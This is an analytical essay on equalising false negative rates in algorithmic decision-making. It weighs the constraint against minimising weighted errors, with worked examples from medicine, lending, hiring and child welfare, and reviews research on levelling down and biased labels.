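If doctors test everyone with an estimated risk of at least 1.5 percent, they miss 1.7 percent of the White patients who have diabetes and less than 0.1 percent of the Asian patients who do. They can bring both rates to 0.7 percent by using a threshold of 0.9 percent for White patients and 2.5 percent for Asian patients. But White patients with risks between 0.9 and 1.5 percent then have tests that are likely to do them more harm than good, given the time and money involved. Asian patients with risks between 1.5 and 2.5 percent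 go without tests that would probably be worth having, so the average outcome gets worse in both groups.

The new thresholds also imply strange weights. At a threshold of 0.9 percent, missing a case counts as about 110 times as bad as an unnecessary test, and at 2.5 percent it counts as 39 times as bad. The hospital would be acting as though missing a White patient's diabetes were nearly three times as bad as missing an Asian patient's. Most people who support equal false negative rates hope to help minorities, and few of them would endorse those weights.

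However, the harm to each patient is small. If 1.5 percent is the right threshold, testing a White patient with a 1.2 percent risk does about a fifth as much harm on average as an unnecessary test, and failing to test an Asian patient with a 2 percent risk does about a third as much. The original gap was also small, at less than two percentage points, so this example is better evidence that the constraint can harm both groups than that the harm is large.

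In hindsight, some patients would benefit from equal false negative rates. Doctors would find ten more cases for every 1,000 White patients with diabetes, but miss at least six more for every 1,000 Asian patients with diabetes. Someone who compares people by their true condition could count those ten White patients as beneficiaries. Before the test, however, neither the patients nor their doctors can distinguish them from the many healthy patients with the same risk.

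Leaving race out of the model causes similar harm. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues found that a model without it underestimates the risk for Asian, black and Hispanic patients and overestimates it for White patients. Nearly 14 percent of Asian patients would miss a test they should expect to benefit from, and about 9 percent of White patients would have a test they should expect to leave them worse off. They accept that using race might encourage false beliefs about biological differences, and that this could outweigh the gains from including it. This is a reason to hesitate over using race in medical formulas, but it doesn't support equalising false negative rates, which requires doctors to use race even more openly.

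### Levelling down

The diabetes thresholds help undiagnosed patients in one group but leave those in the other worse off. Sometimes a decision-maker equalises the rates without helping anyone, which philosophers call levelling down. In the invented loan table, a lender for which a default costs four units does this by refusing 180 creditworthy people in group A.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that the way engineers enforce equality often harms one group without helping the other. Their main example is an imaginary tool that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among black patients than white ones. The hospital first reclassifies some black patients from low to high risk, which catches more cancers but causes more false alarms. It stops when further false alarms would be unacceptable. If a gap remains, the only way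 left to close it is to reclassify some white patients from high to low risk, which leaves more of their cancers undetected without helping any black patient.

This can happen without an engineer intending it, because software normally chooses the shared rate that loses the least accuracy. Accuracy falls least when the software changes the model's least certain decisions, and both groups have some of these. Changing uncertain decisions in both groups therefore usually preserves more accuracy than making all the changes in the worse-served group, which would require changing some fairly confident decisions.

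Mittelstadt and colleagues found this pattern in two popular software packages. They ran Fairlearn's introductory example, which uses census data to predict who has a high income, but allowed a more complex model so that it could treat men and women differently. When they required equal true positive rates, the rate for women rose and the rate for men fell. A method in IBM's AI Fairness 360 package also narrowed the gap between the sexes by raising the lower rate and lowering the higher one.

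The results in computer vision were worse. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite a review by Zietlow and colleagues in which most methods for equalising true positive rates reduced the average rate in every group. None of the methods had checked its error rates on separate data, and Mittelstadt and colleagues suspect that the models had deteriorated. A worse model can have a smaller gap between groups because it makes more mistakes about everyone.

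Developers usually publish only the difference between two groups' false negative rates, so they can announce a success without revealing that both rates went up. Publishing each group's rate before and after the change would show these losses and take very little extra work.

The levelling-down objection is an argument against valuing equality for its own sake. Mittelstadt and colleagues repeat an example in which three people are in a lifeboat that will sink unless one goes overboard. If equality is all that matters, it is better for all three to drown than for two to survive. Many people conclude that a change that is better for nobody cannot be an improvement. An egalitarian can reply that equality is one good among several, so levelling down improves a situation in one respect while making it worse overall. This reply does not help someone who requires exactly equal false negative rates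 whatever else happens, because an exact constraint does not let other goods outweigh equality.

The objection applies only where one group could gain without the other losing. If the college has a fixed number of places, refusing someone in group A makes room for someone in group B. Whether this redistribution is justified depends on what the two applicants gain and lose. Cancer screening is different if the hospital can afford more tests, because testing fewer white patients then does not help black patients.

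### When both groups lose

Levelling down can harm the worse-served group too. Hu and Chen also proved that tightening a fairness constraint can leave both groups worse off. Anyone who always prefers the classifier with the smaller gap will therefore sometimes choose one that is worse for both groups.

A lending example shows how this can happen when the law forbids a lender from using group membership. The lender sees three kinds of file, and it loses four times as much from a default as from refusing a good borrower.

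| File | Group A: would repay | Group A: would default | Group B: would repay | Group B: would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 60 | 3 | 60 | 3 |
| Middling | 30 | 6 | 10 | 2 |
| Weak | 10 | 10 | 30 | 30 |

Without the constraint, the lender approves the strong and middling files. Its false negative rates are 10 percent in group A and 30 percent in group B. It could equalise them by approving the weak files too, but this would add 120 units to its costs. Refusing the middling files instead adds only 8 units, so the lender does that, and both rates rise to 40 percent. Thirty creditworthy people in group A and ten in group B lose their loans, and nobody who was refused before gets one.

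If the rule allows a gap of up to 10 percentage points, the lender refuses a random half of the middling applicants, and the false negative rates are 25 percent for group A and 35 percent for group B. Each tightening of the limit from 20 points to zero makes borrowers in both groups worse off. If the lender could use group membership, it would instead refuse 24 of group A's 36 middling applicants, bringing both rates to 30 percent. This would still help nobody, but it would not hurt group B. Banning the use of group membership can therefore cause an equal-rates rule to harm both groups instead of one.

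Hardt and colleagues saw something similar in the credit-score data, although their constraint was equalized odds. The hypothetical lender became more cautious overall, and people in every racial group who would not default found it slightly harder to get a loan.

### Loans that leave borrowers worse off

A loan can harm the borrower, because someone who defaults may end up with a worse credit record than someone the lender refused. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018), Liu, Dean and colleagues modelled this with credit scores that rise after a borrower repays a loan and fall after a default. They showed that requiring equal false negative rates can lower the average score of the group the requirement is meant to help, even when a lender that only maximised profit would have raised it.

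To illustrate this with the invented loan table, suppose that repaying adds 50 points to a borrower's score and defaulting takes away 200. Of the 300 borrowers in group B who get loans under the original threshold, 270 repay and 30 default, for a total gain of 7,500 points. If a default costs the lender two units, the cheapest way to equalise the false negative rates is to make another 225 loans in group B. Of these borrowers, 135 repay and 90 default, for a total loss of 11,250 points. Creditworthy people in both groups now have the same approval rate, but group B's average score has fallen.

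If a default took away only 100 points, the extra borrowers would lose 2,250 points between them, but group B's average score would still rise. The group would gain 8,250 points overall, compared with 10,500 from the original 300 loans alone. With the larger penalty, a loan raises a borrower's expected score only if they have more than an 80 percent chance of repaying. A lender whose own threshold is at least that high protects its borrowers without meaning to, because it never makes a loan that lowers their expected score.

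This argument assumes that the scores are accurate. If 85 percent of applicants with a score of 0.6 would actually repay, each additional loan to them would raise the borrower's credit score by 12.5 points on average, even with the larger penalty. Liu and colleagues likewise found that a natural form of measurement error widens the range of cases in which fairness constraints do well. Credit scores are also an incomplete measure of welfare. A car loan may let someone keep a job, and a business loan may be worth the risk to someone who can't raise money any other way.

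The result gives reason to doubt that lowering a group's false negative rate always helps the group. The change in threshold that approves more creditworthy applicants also approves more applicants who will default, and the defaulters may lose more than the creditworthy applicants gain. A lender that wants to help disadvantaged borrowers should therefore estimate the effects on both kinds of applicant.

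### Better predictions and other remedies

Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the harm from wrong decisions while keeping a single threshold. A court could collect more data to make fewer mistakes. It could also raise the threshold for detention, which would jail fewer harmless people of every race but release some people who go on to commit crimes. Or it could send risky defendants to a supervision programme instead of jail, so that a mistaken decision does less harm. Similarly, a hospital might pay for more cancer screening instead of arguing over how to divide too few tests.

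Better data are most attractive when the gap exists because someone ignored useful evidence. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine a county where 20 percent of both black and white defendants reoffend, and the court detains anyone with a risk above 30 percent. The court's tool uses prior arrests to sort black defendants into groups with risks of 10, 20 and 40 percent, but gives every white defendant a risk of 20 percent. The scores are calibrated for both races, yet the court detains no white defendants and detains some black defendants who would not have reoffended. If prior arrests are equally informative about white defendants, using them would narrow the gap and prevent crimes. White defendants found to be high-risk would lose their freedom, but they could hardly object to the court considering their records.

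However, more data do not always narrow a gap. Suppose rent records are available only for group A in the loan table, and they show the lender which applicants with a score of 0.6 would repay. Group A's false negative rate would fall from 25 to 4 percent. Group B's would stay at 50 percent, so the gap would grow from 25 to 46 percentage points, even though no borrower who could repay would be worse off. The lender would need better evidence about group B, which may be expensive or impossible to get.

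Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend replacing equality with a minimum standard for every group. For false negatives, that standard is the ceiling on each group's rate described earlier.

They tested the idea on census data by requiring a minimum rate of positive predictions for men and women. As they raised the minimum, the rate for women rose until it matched the rate for men, and then both rose together. An equality constraint brought the rates together partly by lowering the rate for men. As with the college's ceiling, the minimum lost more accuracy than the equality constraint for the same reduction in the gap.

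A minimum standard avoids deliberate levelling down, but it still leaves some people worse off. A lender would make more bad loans and might pass the losses on to all its borrowers through higher interest rates. The standard can also harm the group it is meant to protect. Doctors would have to test White patients with risks well below 0.9 percent to detect the same share of diabetes cases among White patients as among Asian patients, and most of these low-risk patients would be better off without the test. The minimum therefore needs to reflect how much each additional acceptance helps or harms the people accepted.

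### Equality as a message

Levelling down might still be worthwhile if unequal treatment is insulting or makes people feel like second-class citizens. Mittelstadt and colleagues discuss a 1984 American case about social security benefits available to wives and widows but not to husbands and widowers. On their account, the court reasoned that the injury came from the stigma of discrimination and not from the lost money, so taking the benefit away from women would cure the injury just as effectively as giving the benefit to men.

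But taking something away can also send an insulting message. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them. This treated black and white residents equally, since neither could use the pools, and the US Supreme Court upheld the closure in 1971. But by closing the pools, the city told black residents that it would rather have no pools than let them swim with white people.

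Officials in Benton County, Oregon, levelled down for the opposite reason when they stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the state had settled whether same-sex couples could marry. Many gay and lesbian residents saw this as support, because the officials meant it to be temporary and hoped it would hasten equal rights. Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest that developers could similarly make a model less accurate for a company's largest group of customers, which could give the company a commercial reason to improve it for everyone.

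This could be a reasonable tactic for an advertising system, but it would be reckless for a cancer test, where the protest would cause missed diagnoses. It also depends on people knowing what is happening and why. Applicants rarely see a lender's thresholds, so a creditworthy person has no way of knowing that the lender refused them to match another group's false negative rate. If the lender keeps this private, nobody can see the refusal as a sign of equal respect.

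## Can the recorded outcomes be trusted?

The loan and college examples assume that someone knows who would repay or finish. Real decision-makers have only records, which may be wrong or incomplete and may cover very few people from some groups. Each of these problems affects the two formulations differently.

### Biased labels

Suppose a company trains a classifier on managers' ratings of past workers. A positive is an applicant who would do the job well. Managers rate everyone in group A correctly, but mark 40 percent of group B's good workers as poor.

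*Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) examines whether requiring equal false negative rates could undo this kind of damage. In its model, the best possible rule accepts the same share of each group and is wrong equally often in each. As an invented example, suppose group A has 700 applicants and group B has 300. The best rule accepts half of each group, and it misclassifies 30 percent of the people it accepts and 30 percent of those it refuses.

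| Best rule's decision in group B | Good workers | Rated good | Rated poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 105 of 150 | 63 | 87 |
| Refuse | 45 of 150 | 27 | 123 |

If both errors have equal weight, a company that minimises errors against these ratings will learn the managers' bias and refuse everyone in group B, because even in the top row most of them have poor ratings.

The equal-FNR constraint prevents this, because refusing everyone in group B would mean refusing everyone in group A too. The best rule meets the constraint because it refuses 30 percent of the people with good ratings in each group (27 of 90 in group B and 105 of 350 in group A). The managers' mistakes reduce both rows of the table in the same proportion, so they do not affect the false negative rate. Judged by true performance, the constrained classifier makes 300 errors per 1,000 applicants, compared with 360 for the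 unconstrained one.

Blum and Stangl's theorem also covers data that leave out some members of group B. Let k₁ be the share of group B's positives who remain in the data, k₀ the share of its negatives who remain, and m the share of the remaining positives whom someone mislabels. If w is group B's share of the population and e is the best rule's error rate, the constraint recovers the best rule when

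(1 − w)(1 − 2e) + w × [(1 − e)(1 − 2m)k₁ − e × k₀] > 0

and

(1 − w)(1 − 2e) + w × [(1 − e)k₀ − e(1 − 2m)k₁] > 0.

If the first condition fails, refusing everyone looks better than the best rule, and if the second fails, accepting everyone looks better. Both conditions hold whenever group B is at most a quarter of the population and the best rule is wrong less than a third of the time, even if managers mislabel nearly all of group B's good workers. The theorem also assumes equal error weights, equal base rates, unlimited data, and mislabelling that affects group B's good workers at random. Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, proved that the two conditions are necessary as well as sufficient in this model.

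The constraint fails if the mislabelling is the same but the groups are equal in size and the best rule is wrong 40 percent of the time. The first expression is then −0.04. Judged by the recorded outcomes, the best rule makes 420 errors per 1,000 applicants and refusing everyone makes 400, so the constrained company hires nobody. It actually makes 500 errors. Without the constraint, it would have used the best rule for group A and refused everyone in group B, making 450 errors.

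Repeated bias can have the same effect. Suppose group B is 40 percent of the population, the best rule is still wrong 40 percent of the time, and each round of data collection keeps only 60 percent of group B's remaining positives. The first condition holds for three rounds and fails in the fourth.

### When the conditions do not hold

Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, tested the theory on simulated data, using equalized odds as the constraint. They deleted some of the minority group's positives and measured how often the constrained model agreed with the best classifier. Agreement averaged 84 percent with 300 training examples, 94 percent with 3,000 and 98 percent with 30,000. With 3,000 examples and at most a fifth of the minority's positives missing, the unconstrained model did better.

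The constrained model did worse when base rates were unequal. When the best classifier accepted 80 percent of the majority and 50 percent of the minority, the constrained model matched its decisions for only 42 percent of minority members. At the simulation's error rate, the best classifier has false negative rates of 14 percent for the majority and 40 percent for the minority even on correct labels, so any constraint that requires equal rates excludes it.

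The college example also has unequal base rates. Suppose a false negative has a weight of 1.2 and a false positive a weight of 1, and the college's records wrongly list a third of group B's finishers as dropouts. Without the constraint, the college admits group B applicants only if they score 0.8, which raises the group's true false negative rate from 50 to 80 percent. With the constraint, the true rate is 50 percent in both groups, but it would have been 20 percent in both if the records had been correct. The biased records make group B's applicants look like poor risks, so the college equalises the rates by refusing more people in group A instead of admitting more in group B.

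The constraint also loses its advantage when the records list undeserving people as deserving. Let c be the share of a group's recorded positives who are really negative. If the mislabelling is random within each class, a formula from Sharma and Deshpande gives

recorded FNR = (1 − c) × FNR + c × (1 − FPR).

In the hiring example c is zero, so the recorded rate is correct. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (Wang, Liu and Levy, 2020) gives an example in which a quarter of group B's labels are wrong, with some positives recorded as negatives and some negatives as positives. Measured against the recorded labels, a classifier has a false negative rate of 50 percent in both groups, but group B's true rate is 33 percent.

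Arrest records can have this fault. If a positive is a defendant who would not reoffend, the recorded positives include people who committed crimes without being caught. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that Americans of all races use and sell illegal drugs at similar rates, while some states have sent black men to prison on drug charges at 20 to 50 times the rate of white men. If police miss more white offenders, c is higher for white defendants, and the actual false negative rates can differ between the groups even when the recorded rates are equal.

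Mislabelling may also depend on more than the true outcome. Akpinar and colleagues describe a hospital that uses past spending on patients' care as a substitute for their need. Minority patients have had less access to care, so those with high spending tend to be sicker than majority patients with the same spending. A classifier could satisfy equalized odds on these labels and still select minority patients only when they are sicker than the majority patients it selects.

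Someone who minimises weighted errors can sometimes correct for wrong labels by changing the weights. If the company in the hiring example knew that the groups had equal base rates, it could count each good rating in group B 2.33 times, so that good ratings made up half of group B's weighted total, as in group A. The best rule would then have the lowest error again. Blum and Stangl show that this method works for mislabelling alone but can fail when the data also leave people out. Equalized odds fails even for mislabelling alone, because good workers with poor ratings look like false positives. The best rule's recorded false positive rate is 41 percent in group B and 30 percent in group A.

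However, the data cannot show whether any correction is appropriate. If the managers' ratings were accurate, group B's true base rate would be 30 percent. The constraint would then raise the number of errors from 300 to 324, whereas in the earlier case it lowered the number from 360 to 300. As with the two lenders whose data looked identical, someone has to investigate how the records were made.

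When some of one group's positives are mislabelled as negatives at random, minimising weighted errors suffers more than the equal false negative rate constraint does, because it treats every recorded outcome as correct. The constraint does not have this advantage under other kinds of label bias.

### Outcomes that nobody saw

A lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, which researchers call the selective labels problem.

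Suppose the lender in the invented loan table used to approve everyone in group A with a score of 0.6 or more. In group B, it approved everyone with a score of 0.9 but only a third of those with 0.6. It now uses its past borrowers to evaluate a threshold of 0.8. The new rule would refuse 150 of the 690 borrowers in group A who repaid and 65 of the 335 in group B, so the false negative rates appear to be 22 percent for group A and 19 percent for group B. Among all applicants, the rates are 25 and 50 percent. To equalise the rates it can measure, the lender would have to make borrowing slightly harder for group B.

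*Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) proves that, under fairly general conditions, if a past lender gave one group less benefit of the doubt, equalising error rates among approved borrowers leaves a gap among all applicants. The same group is again worse off. In a simulation with 100,000 applicants, this method always set a higher threshold for the disadvantaged group than a method that used every applicant's outcome did.

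A lender that makes no assumptions about the people it refused can only put bounds on the false negative rate. If it had approved only applicants with a score of 0.9, group B would have 270 known repayers and 700 people with unknown outcomes. Group B's false negative rate could be anything from zero, if none of the 700 would repay, to 72 percent, if all would. Group A's could be anything from zero to 43 percent, so the lender could not tell which group had the higher rate. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) develops statistical tests for this situation that account for every distribution of the missing outcomes that the assumptions allow.

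Most lenders are willing to make stronger assumptions. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) contrasts the "known good-bad" approach, which ignores refused applicants, with "reject inference", which estimates how they would have behaved. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) likewise replaces the missing outcomes with a model's predictions to measure gaps between groups. If p is accurate, a group's false negative rate is the sum of p over its refused applicants divided by the sum of p over all its applicants. For group B this gives (195 + 75)/540, or 50 percent.

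The least reliable figure is the 75, because it comes from 375 people with a score of 0.2, to whom nobody has lent. If 40 percent of them would repay, group B's false negative rate is 56 percent, and a lender that wants equal rates has chosen the wrong thresholds. A lender that minimises expected cost with a threshold of 0.8 would refuse these people either way, so the mistake would not change its decisions.

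Missing labels can still bias a cost-minimiser's estimates. Loan officers may have chosen the approved third of group B's applicants with a score of 0.6 for doing well in unrecorded interviews. Those borrowers would then repay more often than the other two-thirds would, and the lender would overestimate p for the people it refused. But the cost-minimiser needs accurate estimates only near its threshold, whereas the equal-FNR constraint needs them for everyone, including the applicants the lender knows least about.

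### Lending in order to learn

The direct remedy is to observe more outcomes. Kallus and Zhou describe work by Lakkaraju and colleagues, who used differences in leniency between judges. A lenient judge releases defendants whom a strict one would have jailed, so researchers can observe how such defendants behave when released.

A lender can also make loans to learn from their outcomes. In *Equal Opportunity in Online Classification with Partial Feedback*, Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2020) designed a method that keeps error rates nearly equal while the lender learns. The lender first lends to everyone, which satisfies the constraint and reveals every outcome. The lender then uses these outcomes to work out which rules have nearly equal rates, and chooses among those rules while still learning from new borrowers. The paper states its results for false positive rates and notes that analogous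 ones hold for false negative rates.

With T applicants, the method makes about √T more errors than the best rule that meets the constraint, and the gap exceeds its permitted size by about 1/T^(1/4), ignoring constants and logarithms. For a million applicants, that is about 1,000 extra errors and 3 percentage points. Halving the excess gap would take about four times as many extra errors. Bechavod and colleagues proved that no method can do better in general. Until the lender has seen many outcomes, it may be unable to tell a rule with equal error rates from one without them. Until then, it can be sure of equal error rates only if it accepts everyone or refuses everyone.

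Lending to everyone may be too expensive, and a court could hardly release every defendant as an experiment. A lender could instead approve a random 5 percent of the people it would normally refuse, and count each one 20 times. In group B, this would mean trial loans to 35 of the 700 people refused, and more than 20 of the 35 would probably default. The estimate of the false negative rate would still have a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

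### Decisions that change the outcome

Sometimes everyone has a recorded outcome, but the decision has altered it. In American child welfare, hotline workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. A positive is a family that someone would report again within six months if nobody investigated. An investigation may prevent the second report, and the family is then recorded as a negative.

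Suppose each of two groups has 100 families that would be reported again without intervention, and a tool flags 60 of them and misses 40. In group A, workers investigate 30 of the flagged families and prevent all 30 second reports, so those families are recorded as negatives. In group B, workers investigate nobody. The recorded false negative rate is 57 percent in group A (40 of 70) and 40 percent in group B (40 of 100), although the tool misses 40 of the 100 families in both groups.

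Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, therefore define error rates by what would have happened without the intervention. The counterfactual false negative rate is

Pr(Ŷ = 0 | Y⁰ = 1),

where Ŷ is the tool's prediction and Y⁰ is the outcome if nobody investigates. *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020) applies equalized odds to these rates and allows a tolerance for the gap between groups.

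Y⁰ is unknown for families that workers investigated, so Coston and colleagues estimate it. One model predicts each family's chance q of a second report without an investigation, and another predicts the chance u that workers would leave the case alone. An investigated family counts as q positives. An uninvestigated one counts as

q + (Y − q)/u,

where Y is 1 if a second report came and 0 if it did not. If q is 0.3 and u is 0.25, a family with a second report counts as 3.1 positives and a family without one as −0.9. These strange numbers average out to 0.3 if the prediction is right. If it is wrong, they correct it, because each uninvestigated family also stands in for three similar ones that workers investigated. The estimated false negative rate is the total for unflagged families divided by the total for all families.

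The method gives the right answer in large samples if either model is correct and three assumptions hold. Investigating one family must not affect another's outcome, and every kind of family must have had some chance of being left alone. The third assumption, which nobody can test, is that the data include everything that influenced both the workers' decisions and the outcomes.

Coston and colleagues used more than 30,000 calls from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to compare a model of Y⁰ with an ordinary model trained on recorded outcomes. They looked at children whom officials later removed from home, who were presumably at very high risk. If each model flagged half of all calls, about the share that workers already investigated, the ordinary model would miss nearly 50 percent of these children and the model of Y⁰ would miss 27 percent.

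This problem seriously undermines both formulations. The ordinary model underestimates the risk to families that investigations help most, so someone who uses it to minimise weighted errors would stop investigating them. Coston and colleagues found that equalising recorded error rates sometimes widened the counterfactual gap.

### Too few positives

Even perfect records may not contain enough people. If a group has n positives, the standard error of its measured false negative rate is

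√(FNR × (1 − FNR)/n).

If a group's true false negative rate is 20 percent and the sample has 50 positives, the standard error of the estimated rate is about 5.7 percentage points, which is too large to check a 5-point tolerance. Reducing it to one point requires 1,600 positives. If only 2 percent of the group is positive, that requires records on 80,000 people.

Comparing two groups is harder because both rates are uncertain. If both true rates are 20 percent, an auditor needs about 500 positives from each group to reduce the 95 percent margin of error for the gap to 5 points.

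Minimising weighted errors does not require knowing any group's false negative rate. It does require estimating p, which is also harder with little data, but small mistakes near the threshold t do little harm, because putting someone on the wrong side of it adds an average loss of (α + β) × |p − t|. If a default costs four units and refusing a good borrower costs one, lending to someone with a true p of 0.78 instead of 0.8 loses only 0.1 units. The estimate can also draw on data from everyone with similar files, whatever their group, as long as those files predict repayment equally well in each group. If they do not, pooling the data will produce the wrong p for the smaller group.

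### Groups within groups

Equal false negative rates across races and across sexes do not guarantee that black women have the same rate as other groups. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, imagine a classifier that accepts all black men and white women and rejects everyone else. If the four groups are the same size and have the same base rate, the false negative rate is 50 percent for each race and each sex, but it is zero for black men and 100 percent for black women.

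Adding a constraint for every combination of attributes quickly becomes impractical. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 combinations, so 10,000 positives spread evenly among them would leave about ten in each. If every combination had a true false negative rate of 20 percent, the standard error of each measured rate would be about 13 percentage points, and about 34 combinations would have a measured rate of 50 percent or more by chance. It is also impossible to equalise the rate across every conceivable group, because the people a classifier wrongly refuses are themselves a group with a false negative rate of 100 percent.

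Kearns and colleagues limit the demand to groups that a fairly simple rule can define from protected attributes, and give larger groups more protection. They work mainly with false positive rates. For false negative rates, their condition is

Pr(g, Y = 1) × |FNR_g − FNR| ≤ γ for every group g,

where Pr(g, Y = 1) is the share of the whole population that belongs to g and is positive, and FNR is the overall rate. If γ is 0.005, a group whose positives make up 10 percent of the population may differ from the overall rate by 5 points. A group whose positives make up 1 percent may differ by 50 points, and one below half a percent has no protection at all.

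With this weighting, the amount of data needed grows only in proportion to the number of attributes, although the number of groups doubles with each added attribute. But the guarantee covers the weighted gap, so it does little to limit the false negative rate of a small group.

To find violations, an auditor takes the people whose actual outcome was positive and trains a model to predict the classifier's decisions from protected attributes alone. If the model does better than chance, it has identified a group with an unusual false negative rate. Kearns and colleagues proved that this search is intractable in the worst case, but ordinary learning software can often do it. Their training method resembles Agarwal and colleagues' two-player game, except that one player is an auditor that searches for the group with the largest weighted gap in false negative rate.

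In tests on crime data with 18 protected attributes, the method produced classifiers that had approximately equal false positive rates across groups and still made useful predictions. *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (2018) extended the tests to four datasets. The method often made classifiers much fairer with a small loss of accuracy. Classifiers that were fair only for single attributes still treated some subgroups very differently.

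Minimising weighted errors has a similar problem because, as Hu objected, an imperfect score cannot be calibrated for every group. Kearns and colleagues point to a parallel method by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues that calibrates scores across many overlapping groups. Small samples limit that method too, but they are a bigger problem for the equal false negative rate constraint. A lender with 50 creditworthy applicants from some group can still make reasonable decisions about most of them, but it cannot show that the group's false negative rate is within 5 points of any other group's.

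## Who is harmed by a false negative in lending, medicine and criminal justice

Better records can show how often a classifier wrongly turns people away, but not whom those mistakes hurt or how badly. Equal false negative rates protect the people who suffer from false negatives, so the constraint protects the wrong people if most of the harm falls on someone else. A weakness of minimising weighted errors is that somebody has to find the weights.

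| Decision | A positive is someone who | A false negative harms | A false positive harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan | would repay | the refused applicant, and the lender slightly | the lender, and often the borrower |
| Job | would do the job well | the rejected applicant | the employer |
| Preventive drug | would otherwise fall ill | the patient | the patient |
| Detention before trial | would reoffend | the victim of the new crime | the jailed defendant |

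The last row calls reoffending the positive outcome, as ProPublica did.

### Lending and hiring

A creditworthy applicant whom a lender refuses may lose a car, a home or the chance to start a business, and can fairly complain that they would have repaid. Someone who gets a loan and defaults may also end up worse off, but they asked for the loan. False negatives are therefore the errors that applicants object to, and the constraint at least concerns the people with a fair complaint.

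The price of a false negative is harder to settle. The usual cutoff for prime-rate loans implies that a default costs the lender about 4.6 times as much as refusing a good borrower. Wu and colleagues consider credit cards from society's point of view and come to the opposite conclusion. They judge that refusing people who deserve credit does much more than ten times as much harm as giving a card to people who cannot repay, because a refusal strains the finances of poorer households. (Their formula gives the ratio the other way up, which makes sense only if default is the positive outcome.)

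If refusing a customer who would repay is ten times as bad as approving one who would default, a bank should approve anyone with at least a one-in-eleven chance of repaying. Ten of every eleven customers at that threshold would default, so the bank would need a subsidy, and many of the defaulters would regret having the card. Wu and colleagues offer the ten-to-one ratio as an illustration, not an estimate. Still, it differs from the lender's ratio by a factor of more than 40, which shows that the ratio depends heavily on whose losses are counted.

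Research could narrow this disagreement by comparing what later happens to applicants just above and just below a lender's cutoff. These applicants are nearly alike, except that only those above the cutoff get loans, so the comparison would show how much a refusal harms a borrower near it.

A regulator that distrusts the weight a lender gives to false negatives can still require equal false negative rates across groups, although it has to estimate whether refused applicants would have repaid. The lender may then comply by wrongly refusing more applicants from the group with the lower rate, unless the regulator also changes the weight or caps each group's rate.

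In hiring, the employer's losses are an even poorer guide to the applicant's. Suppose ten qualified people apply for one job. Nine of them will be rejected however good the classifier is, so the false negative rate is at least 90 percent. An employer that rejects the best candidate and hires the second best loses very little, but the rejected candidate loses as much as if nobody else had been qualified. A rule that minimises the employer's losses gives hardly any weight to the candidate's. Equal false negative rates ensure that the same proportion of qualified applicants from each group get jobs. This constraint fits hiring better than any other setting considered here, provided the employer can tell afterwards who was qualified.

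Equal rates still treat every wrongful refusal as equally bad. Ramnarayan proposes equalising the expected financial harm of these refusals instead of their frequency, which corrects this but keeps the main fault of an exact constraint. For the invented loan table, we can assume that a default costs the lender four units and a wrongful refusal costs it one. We can also assume that a wrongful refusal costs the applicant one unit in group A and two in group B, whose members are poorer.

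If the lender counts the applicants' losses as well as its own, α is 2 in group A and 3 in group B, and the thresholds are 67 and 57 percent. The lender then approves people in group B with a score of 60 percent but refuses people in group A with the same score. The false negative rate is 25 percent in group A and 14 percent in group B. The average creditworthy applicant loses 0.25 units from wrongful refusals in group A and 0.28 in group B.

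This would still break a rule that required exactly equal harm. The cheapest way to comply would be to refuse about 22 more people in group A with a score of 0.9, which would help nobody. Including the applicants' losses in the weight on false negatives avoids this levelling down. Since the extra harm comes from being poor, the lender could base the weight on income instead of on race or sex.

### Patients who bear both errors

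In preventive medicine, the patient usually bears the harm of either error. When doctors prescribe statins to lower cholesterol, a positive is a patient who would have a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years without the drug. A false negative leaves such a patient untreated, and they may have an attack that the drug would have prevented. A false positive exposes a patient to the drug's cost and side effects without any benefit. If there are enough pills, giving one patient the right treatment doesn't harm another.

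Doctors also have a published starting point for weighing false negatives against false positives. In American guidelines, the intermediate-risk category starts at a ten-year risk of 7.5 percent and the high-risk category at 20 percent. Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, treated each figure as a possible threshold for prescribing statins and assumed that the drug cuts everyone's risk by 27.5 percent.

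Under that assumption, the drug lowers a patient's 7.5 percent risk by about 2 percentage points. If 7.5 percent is the right threshold, taking the drug for ten years must be about as bad as a 2 percent chance of a heart attack or stroke. If the right threshold is 20 percent, it must be as bad as a 5.5 percent chance. Patients can understand this comparison, and anyone who particularly dislikes taking pills can choose a higher threshold.

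Pfohl and colleagues judged models by their net benefit, a standard measure for medical predictions. In its simplest form, net benefit is

π × (1 − FNR) − (1 − π) × FPR × t/(1 − t),

where t is the threshold that the patients' preferences justify. The first term is the share of patients whom doctors correctly treat. The second is the share they treat needlessly, multiplied by the price ratio that the threshold implies. Maximising net benefit is the same as minimising expected cost with β/α = t/(1 − t). For statins, they adapted the formula to the assumed reduction in risk.

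Researchers trained models on American insurance records of people aged 40 to 75 with no history of cardiovascular disease. An ordinary model had the highest true positive and false positive rates for black patients and the lowest for Asian patients, in line with how often each group had heart attacks and strokes. They then added a penalty for violating equalized odds, a stronger condition than equal false negative rates alone.

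A weak penalty had little effect on net benefit. A strong one nearly removed the gaps in error rates but lowered net benefit in every racial and ethnic group at both thresholds. Most of the loss arose because the penalty had pushed scores towards the average, so they overstated low risks and understated high ones. Adjusting the thresholds to correct for this recovered most of the net benefit but also brought back the gaps.

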